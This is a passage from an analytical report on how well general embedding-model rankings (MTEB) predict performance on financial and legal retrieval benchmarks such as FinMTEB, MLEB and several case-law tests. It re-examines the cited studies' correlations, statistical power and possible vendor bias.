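A straight-line fit to the seven models gives *b* ≈ 0.64 and *σ*ₑ ≈ 2.4 points. Their MTEB scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.80. For a shortlist whose MTEB scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, it gives 0.26. Both calculations use the same fitted line and the same deviations from it, but the correlation is lower for the shortlist because the differences between its models are much smaller than those deviations.

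The same estimates can be turned into odds. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, a model that leads another by ten MTEB points has about a 97% chance of being better on FinMTEB. With a lead of one point, the chance is only about 57%. (Seven models are too few for these figures to be precise.)

Removing the weakest models from the table one at a time has the expected effect:

| Models kept, by MTEB rank | Rho |
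|---|---|
| All 7 | 0.75 |
| Top 6 | 0.60 |
| Top 5 | 0.30 |
| Top 4 | 0.40 |
| Top 3 | −0.50 |

A rho of −0.50 is weak evidence that the general ranking fails in finance, because three models have only six possible orders and half of them give a negative rho. Regret is more informative with so few models, and it is still 1.66 points.

### What five models can establish

The claim of no correlation comes from a separate comparison, in which Tang and Yang ranked models on each MTEB task type and on its financial counterpart.

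| Task type | Rho | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| STS | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Retrieval | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Reranking | −0.10 | 0.87 |
| Pair classification | −0.30 | 0.62 |
| Clustering | −0.70 | 0.18 |
| Classification | −0.80 | 0.10 |

These figures must come from five models, although the paper's main table has seven. With seven models and no ties, rho can only differ from 1 by a multiple of 1/28, and none of the values above fits that, even after rounding. With five models, rho moves in steps of 0.1. The p-values also match a sample of five.

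Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. Under an exact test, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal is significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.017. Two rankings that differ only by a swap of neighbouring models have a rho of 0.9 but a p-value of 0.083. The approximation that matches the reported p-values is less strict, and a rho of 0.9 would be significant under it. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if MTEB predicted financial performance well.

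We can conclude that a relation is weak only if the whole interval is close to zero. The next table gives the interval for a study that observed a rho of exactly 0.

| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 7 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| 15 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| 44 | −0.30 to 0.30 |

The seven task-type correlations average −0.10, which would be surprising if the true correlation were 0.75 for every task type, so together they deserve some weight. But they are not independent, because the same few models probably appear in all of them. Some of the financial scores are also almost tied. On clustering, for example, bge-large, bge-en-icl, e5-mistral and text-embedding-3-small all score between 57.2 and 58.1, so their order means very little. The individual task types may well predict less than the overall average does, at least among strong models, but five models are too few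 to show this.

### The 2025 version

In *FinMTEB*, Tang and Yang (2025) tested 15 models on the 35 English datasets, but the appendix repeats the correlation values from 2024, so the sample behind them did not grow. The abstract of the version published in November 2025 still describes general benchmarks as "a poor predictor of success on financial tasks".

The new scores allow another comparison, again of seven models but not the same seven. Five of the 15 models have MTEB averages in the 2024 paper. For the other two, *NV-Embed* (2024) gives 72.31 for NV-Embed-v2, and Muennighoff and colleagues give 38.33 for BERT, an early general language model.

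The FinMTEB average is a mean over task types, while these MTEB averages are means over 56 datasets. To make the averages more comparable, the table below also averages the financial scores in two other ways. One weights all 35 financial datasets equally. The other weights each task type by its share of the MTEB datasets, such as 15 of 56 for retrieval.

| Model | MTEB | FinMTEB, by task type | FinMTEB, by dataset | FinMTEB, with MTEB's weights |
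|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 72.31 | 63.2 | 65.3 | 62.4 |
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 62.0 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 60.3 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 59.8 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT | 38.33 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| **Rho with MTEB** | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
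| **Regret** | | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With the published averages, rho is 0.89, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.98. Removing BERT, which is so weak that any benchmark would rank it last, only lowers rho to 0.83. Much as before, rho then falls to 0.70 for the top five models, 0.40 for the top four and −0.50 for the top three.

Matching the weights removes most of the remaining disagreement. NV-Embed-v2, the MTEB leader, then also ranks first of the seven in finance, although its 0.4-point lead over e5-mistral is too small to rely on. The top three models are within two points of one another under every weighting, so the choice among them matters little for the average. NV-Embed-v2 and bge-en-icl are more than five points ahead of e5-mistral on MTEB but at most 0.4 points ahead in finance. Training on data similar to MTEB's could explain this difference, but so could the different mix of financial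 tasks.

Regret grows if the buyer can choose from all 15 models. Fin-E5, a finance-adapted model that Tang and Yang trained, has the highest average at 67.7, followed by voyage-3-large, a commercial general-purpose model, at 67.6. NV-Embed-v2 is about 4.4 points behind both. A buyer can't use an old ranking to find models missing from it, and here those omissions lose the buyer more points than any mistake in the order of the seven models.

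Two details are reasons for caution about the financial scores. Between the 2024 and 2025 versions, the averages of bge-large and instructor-base each rose by 4.1 points, while those of e5-mistral, bge-en-icl and text-embedding-3-small stayed the same. The 2024 appendix also lists an average of 57.4 for NV-Embed-v2, although the seven task scores beside it average 63.2. Separately, the two benchmarks overlap slightly because both include FiQA, a set of financial questions, which makes agreement between them a little more likely.

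### Domain and difficulty

Scores can fall on financial text because the models understand it poorly, or because the financial datasets are simply harder. FinMTEB's sentences average 26.4 words or word pieces, compared with 18.2 in MTEB. To separate the two explanations, Tang and Yang measured each dataset's complexity in four ways:

- how often GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer when they turned the examples into questions
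- the entropy of the words, which is higher when a text is less predictable
- the Gunning fog index, a readability formula that combines sentence length with the share of long words
- the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence

They sorted the datasets into low, medium and high complexity on each measure and averaged the seven models' scores within each group. The average was lower on the financial datasets in every group. They then fitted a straight line of score against complexity for each benchmark, and MTEB's line always had the higher intercept.

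| Complexity measure | Intercept, MTEB | Intercept, FinMTEB | Slope, MTEB | Slope, FinMTEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini's error rate | 0.662 | 0.610 | −0.219 | −0.464 |
| Readability | 0.874 | 0.698 | −0.028 | −0.020 |
| Entropy | 0.591 | 0.477 | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| Distance between linked words | 1.234 | 0.936 | −0.270 | −0.181 |

The gap between the MTEB and FinMTEB regression lines depends on the complexity at which it is measured, because the lines have different slopes. Tang and Yang treat the difference between the intercepts, which is the gap at a complexity of zero, as the effect of the domain. They say they rescaled all the variables to run from 0 to 1, but an intercept of 1.234 would then be above the highest possible score. This regression therefore probably used the original distances, and real sentences never have an average distance of zero. At FinMTEB's average of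 2.85, the predicted scores are 0.464 for MTEB and 0.420 for FinMTEB, a gap of 4 points instead of the 30 between the intercepts.

The slopes only partly support Tang and Yang's claim that greater complexity hurts models more on financial text than on MTEB. The claim holds when complexity is measured by the error rate and, weakly, by entropy. On the other two measures, scores fall faster on MTEB.

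A more basic problem is that sentence complexity is only part of what makes a task hard. A search task also gets harder with a larger collection, more near-duplicate documents or worse labels, and a classification task gets harder with more categories. GPT-4o mini's error rate might reflect some of this, but a language model may also make more errors because a question is financial. Adjusting for its errors could remove part of the domain effect that the analysis is meant to isolate. The evidence shows that sentence complexity doesn't explain the whole fall in scores, but it doesn't show that unfamiliarity with finance explains the rest. Finance doesn't look especially hard in search, where NV-Embed-v2 scored 70.6 on FinMTEB's retrieval datasets and 61.2 in Velev's test on BEIR.

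For choosing a model, this distinction matters less than it seems. The score of model *m* in domain *d* can be split into four parts:

$$s_{md}=\mu+\alpha_m+\delta_d+\gamma_{md}$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *α*ₘ is the model's general quality, and *δ*_d raises or lowers every model's score in that domain equally. The last term, *γ*ₘ_d, is how much better or worse the model does in this domain than the other terms predict. Uniformly harder datasets change only *δ*_d, which affects neither rho nor regret, and only *γ*ₘ_d can change the order of the models.

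Tang and Yang's analysis of variance has the same limitation. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the domain. For each task type, they pooled the datasets, drew 50 examples at random, scored a model on them, and repeated this 500 times. Doing this for seven models on two benchmarks gave 7,000 scores per task type. The effect size below, partial eta squared, is the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that neither factor explains.

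| Task type | Effect of model | Effect of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Reranking | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Summarisation | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| STS | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Clustering | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Classification | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Pair classification | 0.00 | 0.63 |

(The 2024 paper's summary table has the two STS values the wrong way round. The values here follow from the full results in its appendix.)

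The domain has a larger effect than the model for five task types, but for retrieval the model matters far more. Neither column shows whether the ranking of models changes between domains, because the analysis for each task type leaves out the interaction between model and domain, *γ*ₘ_d. The very small p-values add little evidence, since repeated draws from the same datasets don't provide new models or new datasets.

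For the overall averages, the 2024 paper reports a model effect of 0.00 and concludes that the models' strengths and weaknesses balance out. The 0.00 seems to be a rounding error, because the reported F statistic of 1.34, with 6 and 6 degrees of freedom, corresponds to an effect of (6 × 1.34)/(6 × 1.34 + 6) = 0.57.

### Where counting words works best

FinMTEB does show one clear reversal, on financial STS. A bag-of-words model, which represents a text only by how often each word occurs, had the best score, 48.5. Echo, the best neural model, scored 43.8, and bge-en-icl only 32.3. BERT scored 37.9, better than eight newer models, including NV-Embed-v2 and both OpenAI models. A buyer who chose a model for this task from the top of the MTEB ranking would have done worse than with bag-of-words, which needs no training.

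Tang and Yang suggest that annual reports contain so much standard wording that it obscures the differences between texts, and that a bag-of-words model benefits from exact matches of financial terms. This is plausible and consistent with BM25's strength on formulaic legal language. They also argue that specialised terms reduce the overlap between texts, but less overlap should make a bag-of-words model perform worse. They present no experiment that tests their explanation.

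The result comes from only two English datasets, both made from company reports. One, FinSTS, tests whether models detect subtle changes of meaning, a narrower task than judging general similarity. Counting words did badly on other tasks, such as retrieval, where it scored 20.8 and most modern models scored above 60.

### What training on finance adds

Fin-E5 is e5-mistral-7b-instruct with a small amount of further training. Tang and Yang started from expert-checked financial questions and answers. For each text, they used a language model to describe someone who might use it, such as a compliance officer, then to write a new question for that person and a document that answered it. This produced 19,467 training examples. Training ran for 100 steps of 128 examples each, less than one pass through the data. Tang and Yang checked the training data for overlap with FinMTEB and report finding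 none.

| Task type | e5-mistral | Fin-E5 | Gain | voyage-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 64.49 | 75.65 | +11.16 | 68.61 |
| Pair classification | 73.94 | 80.14 | +6.20 | 65.19 |
| STS | 38.00 | 43.42 | +5.42 | 41.45 |
| Retrieval | 67.49 | 71.05 | +3.56 | 74.63 |
| Reranking | 98.75 | 98.96 | +0.21 | 99.38 |
| Clustering | 57.83 | 56.50 | −1.33 | 59.44 |
| Summarisation | 52.75 | 47.97 | −4.78 | 64.84 |
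| **Mean** | 64.75 | 67.67 | +2.92 | 67.65 |

The comparison with e5-mistral is a fair test of the extra training, because the two models are otherwise the same. The average gain is 2.9 points, and more than half of it comes from classification. Showing that the gain is specific to finance would also require running both models on MTEB, since the extra training might have improved performance on any text.

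Tang and Yang go further, saying that domain-specific models significantly outperform general-purpose ones. But Fin-E5 leads voyage-3-large by only 0.02 points overall and trails it by 3.6 points on retrieval. On this evidence, voyage-3-large is the better choice for a bank building a search tool, and Fin-E5 is the better choice for one sorting news by sentiment.

Other finance-adapted models also have mixed results. *Adaptation of Embedding Models to Financial Filings via LLM Distillation* (2025) cites a model trained on 14.3 million financial query-passage pairs. It ranked the right passage first for 62.8% of queries, compared with 39.2% for OpenAI's best general-purpose model. In *FinBERT2* (2025), however, the finance-trained Fin-Retriever-large scored 0.752 nDCG@10, above OpenAI's smaller text-embedding-3-small (0.726) but below text-embedding-3-large (0.781). Further training on finance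 seems to help a given model, but a stronger general model can still outperform the finance-trained one.

### Japanese finance and ESG text

The leading general model also did best on a Japanese financial benchmark. *JFinTEB* (Suzuki, 2026) compared 14 models on 11 financial tasks. Sarashina, which Suzuki describes as the state of the art on the general Japanese benchmark JMTEB, had the highest average score, 80.9, compared with 79.4 for the next model. It came second on retrieval, 0.5 points behind jina-embeddings-v3, so choosing it by its general score would have sacrificed very little performance.

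The selection of tasks probably favoured this outcome slightly. Suzuki excluded a task if smaller models beat larger ones in at least two of three model families, because this suggested unreliable results. The rule removed one task, a news classification dataset with only 46 test examples. Dropping such a small dataset is reasonable, but the same rule can also remove tasks where the domain really does reverse the usual order.

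*Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* (Saad, Cretì and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in a field close to finance, text about companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The test used 312 English and 312 Italian queries. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries and three documents for each: one relevant (grade 3), one somewhat relevant (grade 2) and one irrelevant (grade 0). An ESG expert then reviewed every record.

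The models only had to order those three documents, so the scores are very high. This study's version of nDCG uses the grades directly, so the best order has a DCG of 3 + 2 × 0.631 = 4.262. A random order has an expected DCG of (5/3) × (1 + 0.631 + 0.5) = 3.552, so random ordering would score about 0.83 on average. The English scores ranged from 0.952 to 0.983.

Those differences are larger than they look. Ranking the somewhat relevant document above the relevant one gives an nDCG of 0.913, and the study's other metrics show that the models almost always put the irrelevant document last. An average of 0.983 therefore means that the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, swapped the top two documents for about 20% of queries. The weakest model swapped them for about 56%. However, telling a relevant document from a somewhat relevant one, when a language model wrote both to order, is very different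 from finding one passage among thousands of company reports.

Saad and colleagues did not compare their ranking with MTEB's, so their study doesn't test whether general scores predict performance on ESG text. Within ESG text, the English and Italian rankings correlate with a rho of 0.62, and gemini-embedding-001 falls from fifth in English to thirteenth in Italian. The top model in English ranks third in Italian, only 0.4 points behind text-embedding-3-large.

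## Legal text

In finance, general benchmark scores predicted more than Tang and Yang claimed. Butler, Butler and Malec (2025) make a similar case for law in *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, arguing that a model can do well at general search without doing well at legal search, and that training on legal text helps. All three work for Isaacus, which sells Kanon 2 Embedder, the legal embedding model that came first on their benchmark. Later tests on Canadian and British case law, by researchers outside the company, can be used to check both of their claims.

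### MTEB's legal tasks and the AILA labels

MTEB's legal benchmark, MTEB(Law), has eight retrieval datasets: five in English, two in German and one in Chinese. Two of the English ones, AILA Casedocs and AILA Statutes, come from a 2019 competition on Indian law and are also part of RTEB.

Each AILA query describes the facts of an Indian Supreme Court case. The correct answers are the earlier cases, or the statutes, that the lawyers in that case cited. The organisers relied on citations because having legal experts find the relevant texts would have been too expensive and slow. Butler and colleagues inspected the pairs and found many in which the two texts were unrelated.

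In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) use the 1932 case *Donoghue v Stevenson* to show that a judgment can cite a case with very different facts. May Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer that contained a decomposed snail, and courts around the world still cite her case for points of law unconnected with snails or ginger beer. If a judgment about a faulty lift cited *Donoghue*, a model given only the facts of the lift accident would have to retrieve a case about contaminated ginger beer.

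The explanation is convincing, but neither paper counts the bad pairs. A precedent can also be useful to a lawyer when its facts look different, so some of the odd pairs may be correct but hard to match. Low scores could result from either. On the model card for its small legal model, *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny*, JudicialMind lists 40.7 on AILA Casedocs and 85.9 on a consumer-contracts dataset from the same benchmark.

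Wrong labels of this kind affect two of the eight datasets, and they probably add noise to the ranking more than they favour any one model. Without AILA, the English part of MTEB(Law) has only three datasets, two about consumer terms of service and one about legislation, so a firm that searches English-language judgments would learn very little from them.

### What MLEB contains

Isaacus released MLEB in October 2025 with scores for 21 models. It has ten datasets, seven of them new, and covers the US, the UK, the EU, Australia, Ireland and Singapore. The metric is nDCG@10.

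| Area | Dataset | Queries | What the model has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case law | Bar Exam QA | 117 | US bar exam questions with cases and textbook passages |
| Case law | SCALR | 120 | Questions put to the US Supreme Court with its holdings |
| Case law | Singaporean Judicial Keywords | 500 | Law reporters' catchwords with judgments |
| Case law | GDPR Holdings | 500 | Facts of EU data-protection cases with the decisions |
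| Contracts | Contractual Clause Retrieval | 90 | Definitions of clause types with example clauses |
| Contracts | License TL;DR | 65 | Summaries of software licences with the full texts |
| Contracts | Consumer Contracts QA | 198 | Questions about online terms of service with clauses |
| Regulation | Australian Tax Guidance | 112 | Taxpayers' questions with government guidance |
| Regulation | Irish Legislative Summaries | 500 | Long titles with Irish Acts |
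| Regulation | UK Legislative Long Titles | 78 | Long titles with UK Acts |

Most of these labels are more trustworthy than AILA's, because the query and the answer describe the same thing. For the two legislation datasets, for example, a program cut the long title from each Act and used it as the query. This guarantees a correct pair, but few people search for a statute by typing its official description. The tax questions are closer to real searches because taxpayers posted them on a government forum. The correct answers are the official guidance that someone linked in reply.

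### Gemini first on one list and seventh on the other

Butler and colleagues found that Gemini Embedding ranked first on MTEB but only seventh on MLEB, while Voyage 3.5 ranked 23rd on MTEB and third on MLEB. They conclude that general and legal search don't necessarily need the same qualities. They don't name the MTEB leaderboard they used, but their phrase "general multilingual information retrieval tasks" suggests it was the multilingual one.

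Most task types on the MTEB leaderboard don't involve search, while MLEB tests only search, so a model can rank differently on the two simply because it is better or worse at the other tasks. MLEB also tested only 20 models besides Voyage 3.5, so it can't have included all 22 that ranked above Voyage 3.5 on MTEB.

A fairer comparison uses the same models and only MTEB's retrieval scores. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), the technical report on a small Google model, has multilingual MTEB scores for seven of the models on MLEB. The table gives each model's rank among the seven in brackets. (MLEB's "E5 Large Instruct" is presumably multilingual-e5-large-instruct.)

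| Model | MTEB, all tasks | MTEB, retrieval | MLEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding | 68.4 (1) | 67.7 (1) | 80.9 (1) |
| text-embedding-3-large | 58.9 (6) | 59.3 (4) | 78.9 (2) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 64.3 (2) | 64.7 (2) | 77.1 (3) |
| EmbeddingGemma | 61.2 (4) | 62.5 (3) | 75.2 (4) |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m-v2.0 | 53.7 (7) | 54.8 (6) | 73.9 (5) |
| BGE-M3 | 59.6 (5) | 54.6 (7) | 69.4 (6) |
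| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 63.2 (3) | 57.1 (5) | 68.1 (7) |
| **Rho with MLEB** | 0.32 | 0.79 | |

The general ranking looks nearly useless for law when it is based on the all-task average (rho = 0.32), but rho rises to 0.79 when it is based on the retrieval scores. The E5 model accounts for much of the difference. It scores highest of the seven models at matching sentences with their translations, which raises its average but does not help with legal search.

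With only seven models, the 95% interval for 0.79 runs from 0.08 to 0.97. The MTEB scores also cover many languages, while MLEB's texts are in English. Still, the regret among these seven models is zero because Gemini ranks first on both benchmarks.

None of the seven is a Voyage model, so this table can't explain the jump from 23rd to third. RTEB is more informative here because it tests only retrieval. In the scores that Octen published, Gemini and Voyage 3.5 were only one place apart on both the public and the private datasets. (RTEB includes legal datasets, so it is not a purely general benchmark.)

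If all 21 MLEB models are available, choosing Gemini means scoring 5.1 points lower than with Kanon 2, compared with an average loss of 9.1 points from picking a model at random.

### Different rankings within the law

Gemini's seventh place is an average of very different results. The table gives scores for five of the models, with ranks out of 21.

| Model | Case law | Contracts | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
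| Kanon 2 Embedder | 83.0 (1) | 84.7 (3) | 91.5 (1) |
| Voyage 3 Large | 82.3 (2) | 86.1 (1) | 89.9 (3) |
| Voyage Law 2 | 78.6 (4) | 81.7 (7) | 79.1 (21) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 76.1 (7) | 84.2 (4) | 87.5 (7) |
| Gemini Embedding | 75.5 (8) | 77.9 (9) | 91.1 (2) |

Choosing Gemini would lose only 0.4 points on regulation but 8.2 on contracts. Voyage Law 2, which Voyage AI built for legal search, ranks fourth on case law and last on regulation.

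Across all 21 models, the rankings on case law and contracts agree closely (rho = 0.95). The ranking on regulation agrees less well with either (0.66 and 0.68). This may reflect the choice of datasets more than regulation itself, since the task in two of the three regulation datasets is to match an Act with its own long title. A firm that works mainly with one kind of document should look at the column for that kind and at the datasets behind it.

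### A lead of 0.32 points

Kanon 2 averages 86.03 on MLEB and Voyage 3 Large 85.71. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points per query, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the ten-dataset average is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{25}{10}\sqrt{\frac{1}{117}+\frac{1}{120}+\dots+\frac{1}{198}}\approx0.7$$

The lead is less than half of that and would have to be about 1.4 points to pass the usual threshold. Most of the error comes from the small datasets. License TL;DR, with 65 queries, contributes more than twice as much to the sum under the square root as the three 500-query datasets combined.

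The scores in individual legal areas don't show whether Kanon 2 or Voyage 3 Large is better either. Kanon 2 leads by 0.6 points on case law and 1.6 on regulation, and Voyage 3 Large leads by 1.4 on contracts, but the standard errors are between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Kanon 2's 5.1-point lead over Gemini is far too large to result from the choice of queries.

### When the benchmark's maker sells the winning model

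Butler and colleagues disclose that Isaacus made Kanon 2 and sponsored MLEB, and they published the data and code. The ranking is still useful to the company. LlamaIndex's developer documentation page *Isaacus Embeddings* calls Kanon 2 "the world's most accurate legal embedding model" on MLEB without mentioning the margin.

A company that builds both a model and a test can favour its model without meaning to, because it chooses tasks that it considers important and has probably trained for. Isaacus also kept half of the SCALR and Consumer Contracts QA queries for validation. If it used them to choose between versions of Kanon 2, it had an advantage over competitors that lacked those queries. Butler and colleagues warn that some competitors could also have an advantage, because the default terms of Voyage AI, Jina and Google allow them to train on some customers' data, which could include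 benchmark queries. They couldn't test Cohere's models because Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking.

MLEB has since changed in a way that widened Kanon 2's lead over text-embedding-3-large. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (Saka, August 2026) reports an MLEB score of 81.9 for Kanon 2, down from 86.0, and 70.8 for text-embedding-3-large, down from 78.9. The scores could have fallen without any change to the models. Saka describes MLEB as having ten datasets but lists results for twelve, and JudicialMind calls this version MLEB-12.

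Both added datasets cover case law. One is Legal RAG Bench, which Isaacus built, and the other uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Kanon 2's scores on contracts and regulation are the same as in 2025, but its case-law score fell from 83.0 to 75.6. There are now six case-law datasets and three each for contracts and regulation, so the new average is (6 × 75.6 + 3 × 84.7 + 3 × 91.5)/12, or about 81.9. The additions therefore account for the whole drop in the average.

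The last column below shows each model's average score on the two added datasets, calculated as (12 × new average − 10 × old average) / 2. This assumes that scores on the original ten datasets did not change.

| Model | Ten datasets | Twelve datasets | Average on the two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86.0 | 81.9 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 83.0 | 75.9 | 41 |
| Gemini Embedding | 80.9 | 72.1 | 28 |
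| text-embedding-3-large | 78.9 | 70.8 | 30 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 77.1 | 69.9 | 34 |

Kanon 2's lead over Gemini nearly doubled, from 5.1 points to 9.8. The new datasets may well be harder and more realistic, but half of the new material came from Kanon 2's developer.

Some published scores are listed under the wrong version of the benchmark. The GreenLeaf paper lists Voyage Law 2 at 79.6 alongside twelve-dataset scores, but that figure matches the model's old ten-dataset average. GreenLeaf scores 75.1 in the paper and 78.3 on its model card. The six case-law results are the same in both, but the card reports higher scores on the other six datasets.

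### Two case-law tests with opposite winners

For Legal RAG Bench, Butler and Butler took 4,876 passages from a handbook on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They wrote 100 questions, deliberately using few words from the passages that answered them. Kanon 2 retrieved the labelled passage for 86% of the questions, compared with 53% for Gemini Embedding and 52% for text-embedding-3-large.

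Those gaps are too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 questions, but the practical difference is smaller. When two language models answered the questions from the retrieved passages, 94% of the answers were correct with Kanon 2 and 76.5% with text-embedding-3-large. This 17.5-point advantage is about half of Kanon 2's advantage in finding the labelled passage. With text-embedding-3-large, at least 24% of the answers must have been correct without the labelled passage, possibly because other passages contained the answer or the language models could answer without any passage.

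In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on Canadian case law. They had a language model write 532 questions based on real judgments, some in a layperson's style and some in a lawyer's. Law students and a paralegal then searched for relevant cases with their usual research tools and found about six per question. The embedding models, chosen partly for their high MLEB ranks, had to find these cases among 1,117 documents. The table shows nDCG@10 for plain embedding search, with the documents split into pieces at three different maximum lengths.

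| Model | 1,024 characters | 4,096 characters | 8,192 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 0.441 | 0.472 | 0.487 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | not tested | 0.489 | 0.396 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.419 | 0.433 | 0.446 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.422 | 0.419 | 0.426 |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 0.385 | 0.394 | 0.388 |

Kanon 2 scored lowest of the embedding models at every length, although it had beaten Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 4.5 points and EmbeddingGemma by 16 on MLEB's case law. BM25 scored far lower than any of them, with 0.163 at best, so its strength on formulaic legal language did not carry over to questions in ordinary sentences.

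The 532 questions come in groups of up to eight variations on the same situation, so they provide less evidence than 532 independent questions would. The standard error of a difference between two models would be about 1.1 points if every question counted separately, and about 3 if each group counted only once. Gemini Embedding 001's lead of 5.6 to 9.9 points over Kanon 2 is probably not due to chance, except perhaps at the shortest length. Qwen's lead of 3.4 to 5.8 points is less certain.

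Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions, which may have favored Google's embedding models. That would not explain why Kanon 2 also trailed Qwen. The researchers had no obvious motive for bias against Isaacus, which, like Google, gave them free use of its models. Zhao and colleagues checked for missing labels by having experts judge the results of the four best systems on 30 questions. Only one pair of systems swapped ranks on each metric.

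Isaacus also sells a reranker, which raised Kanon 2's score at the longest setting from 0.388 to 0.449. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and EmbeddingGemma reached 0.456 and 0.458 with the same reranker. A firm that planned to use a reranker could therefore choose any of the three embedding models with little effect on this metric, although it would have concluded from Legal RAG Bench that the choice mattered.

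The models' ranking also changed with the wording of the questions. In the best system built on each model, Qwen led EmbeddingGemma by 0.508 to 0.475 on lawyers' questions but trailed by 0.442 to 0.468 on laypeople's. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

### Does legal training help?

Butler and colleagues observe that the three best models on MLEB were all optimised for law to some degree. Kanon 2 was the most specialised, having been trained largely on legal documents. Voyage 3 Large and Voyage 3.5 are general-purpose models, so their success is also evidence for good general training. Voyage Law 2, an older model also optimised for law, came eighth and beat text-embedding-3-large by 0.7 points.

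However, seven models rank above Voyage Law 2, including Gemini and two sizes of Qwen3, which are not legal models. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scores 2.3 points higher than Voyage Law 2. As in finance, newer general-purpose models outscore an older specialized one.

Comparing models that differ only in their legal training would be more informative. GreenLeaf and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B come close to such a pair, since both use the Qwen3 architecture and are about the same size. In Saka's results, GreenLeaf scores 5.2 points higher on the twelve-dataset MLEB and 2.2 points higher on MTEB(Law).

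The larger gain on MLEB may reflect the choice of training data. JudicialMind names six jurisdictions in GreenLeaf's training data, the same six that MLEB covers. (The paper mentions more than 40 jurisdictions.) It also names tax guidance, an unusual category that MLEB includes. Saka removed training texts that matched or nearly matched test texts, but this would not remove other documents of the same kinds. Legal training probably did help, but the MTEB(Law) gain may better estimate how much it would help in a jurisdiction the developer did not target.

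### UK-PRBENCH

*UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, September 2026) is the most direct comparison of general and legal rankings. It uses paragraphs from a collection of 64,284 UK judgments that cite a specific paragraph of an earlier case. Each citing paragraph is a query, with the citation masked, and the cited paragraph is the only correct answer. The test has 4,403 queries and 8,739 candidate paragraphs, including incorrect ones from the same judgments as the correct answers. A second version adds the paragraphs before and after to each query and candidate.

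The study tested five models chosen from MTEB and three from MLEB, then trained all eight further on 15,363 examples. It also trained BERT and Legal-BERT, two older language models. The table shows how often each model ranked the cited paragraph first.

| Model | Chosen from | Single paragraph | With context | Single, after training | With context, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dinghy-law-4b-v1 | MLEB | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
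| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | MTEB | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| LGAI-Embedding-Preview | MLEB | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | MTEB | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | MTEB | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| jasper-token-compression-600M | MLEB | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| bge-m3 | MTEB | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | MTEB | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
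| BERT | neither | – | – | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Legal-BERT | neither | – | – | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Before the extra training, the legal model dinghy-law-4b-v1 led on nine of ten measures and tied with Qwen3-Embedding-4B on the other. The measures count how often the cited paragraph appears in the first 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 results, with single paragraphs or with context. The tie was on the first result with single paragraphs. The legal model led Qwen by 1 or 2 points on the other single-paragraph measures and by 3 or 4 points with context. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the queries, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.7 points, so the leads with context are probably real and those of 1 point may not be.

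This supports a modest benefit from legal training, but it is weaker evidence for using MLEB to choose models. Premasiri and Ranasinghe label all three MLEB choices as legal-domain models, but before the extra training, two of them (LGAI-Embedding-Preview and jasper-token-compression-600M) scored lower on every measure than Qwen3-Embedding-4B, from the MTEB group. The MTEB group is also weaker than its label suggests, because it includes bge-m3, which scored 13 points below Gemini on MTEB's multilingual retrieval tasks in 2025.

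The original MLEB table includes four of the models and ranks them in this order: Qwen3-Embedding-4B, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, snowflake-arctic-embed-l-v2.0 and bge-m3. UK-PRBENCH ranks them in nearly the same order, with the middle two almost tied. MLEB therefore closely predicted how these general models would rank on British case law, but the model with the highest MLEB score came last in the Canadian test.

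The results after training are much less reliable. Premasiri and Ranasinghe trained every model with the same settings, and two models that had put the right paragraph first for 36% of queries fell to 3% and 11%. This drop suggests that the training went wrong. The loss function they list, SpladeLoss, is normally for models that learn word weights rather than dense embeddings. They also report that dinghy's recall with context falls from 0.79 in the first ten results to 0.76 in the first twenty, which is impossible because recall can't fall when more results count.

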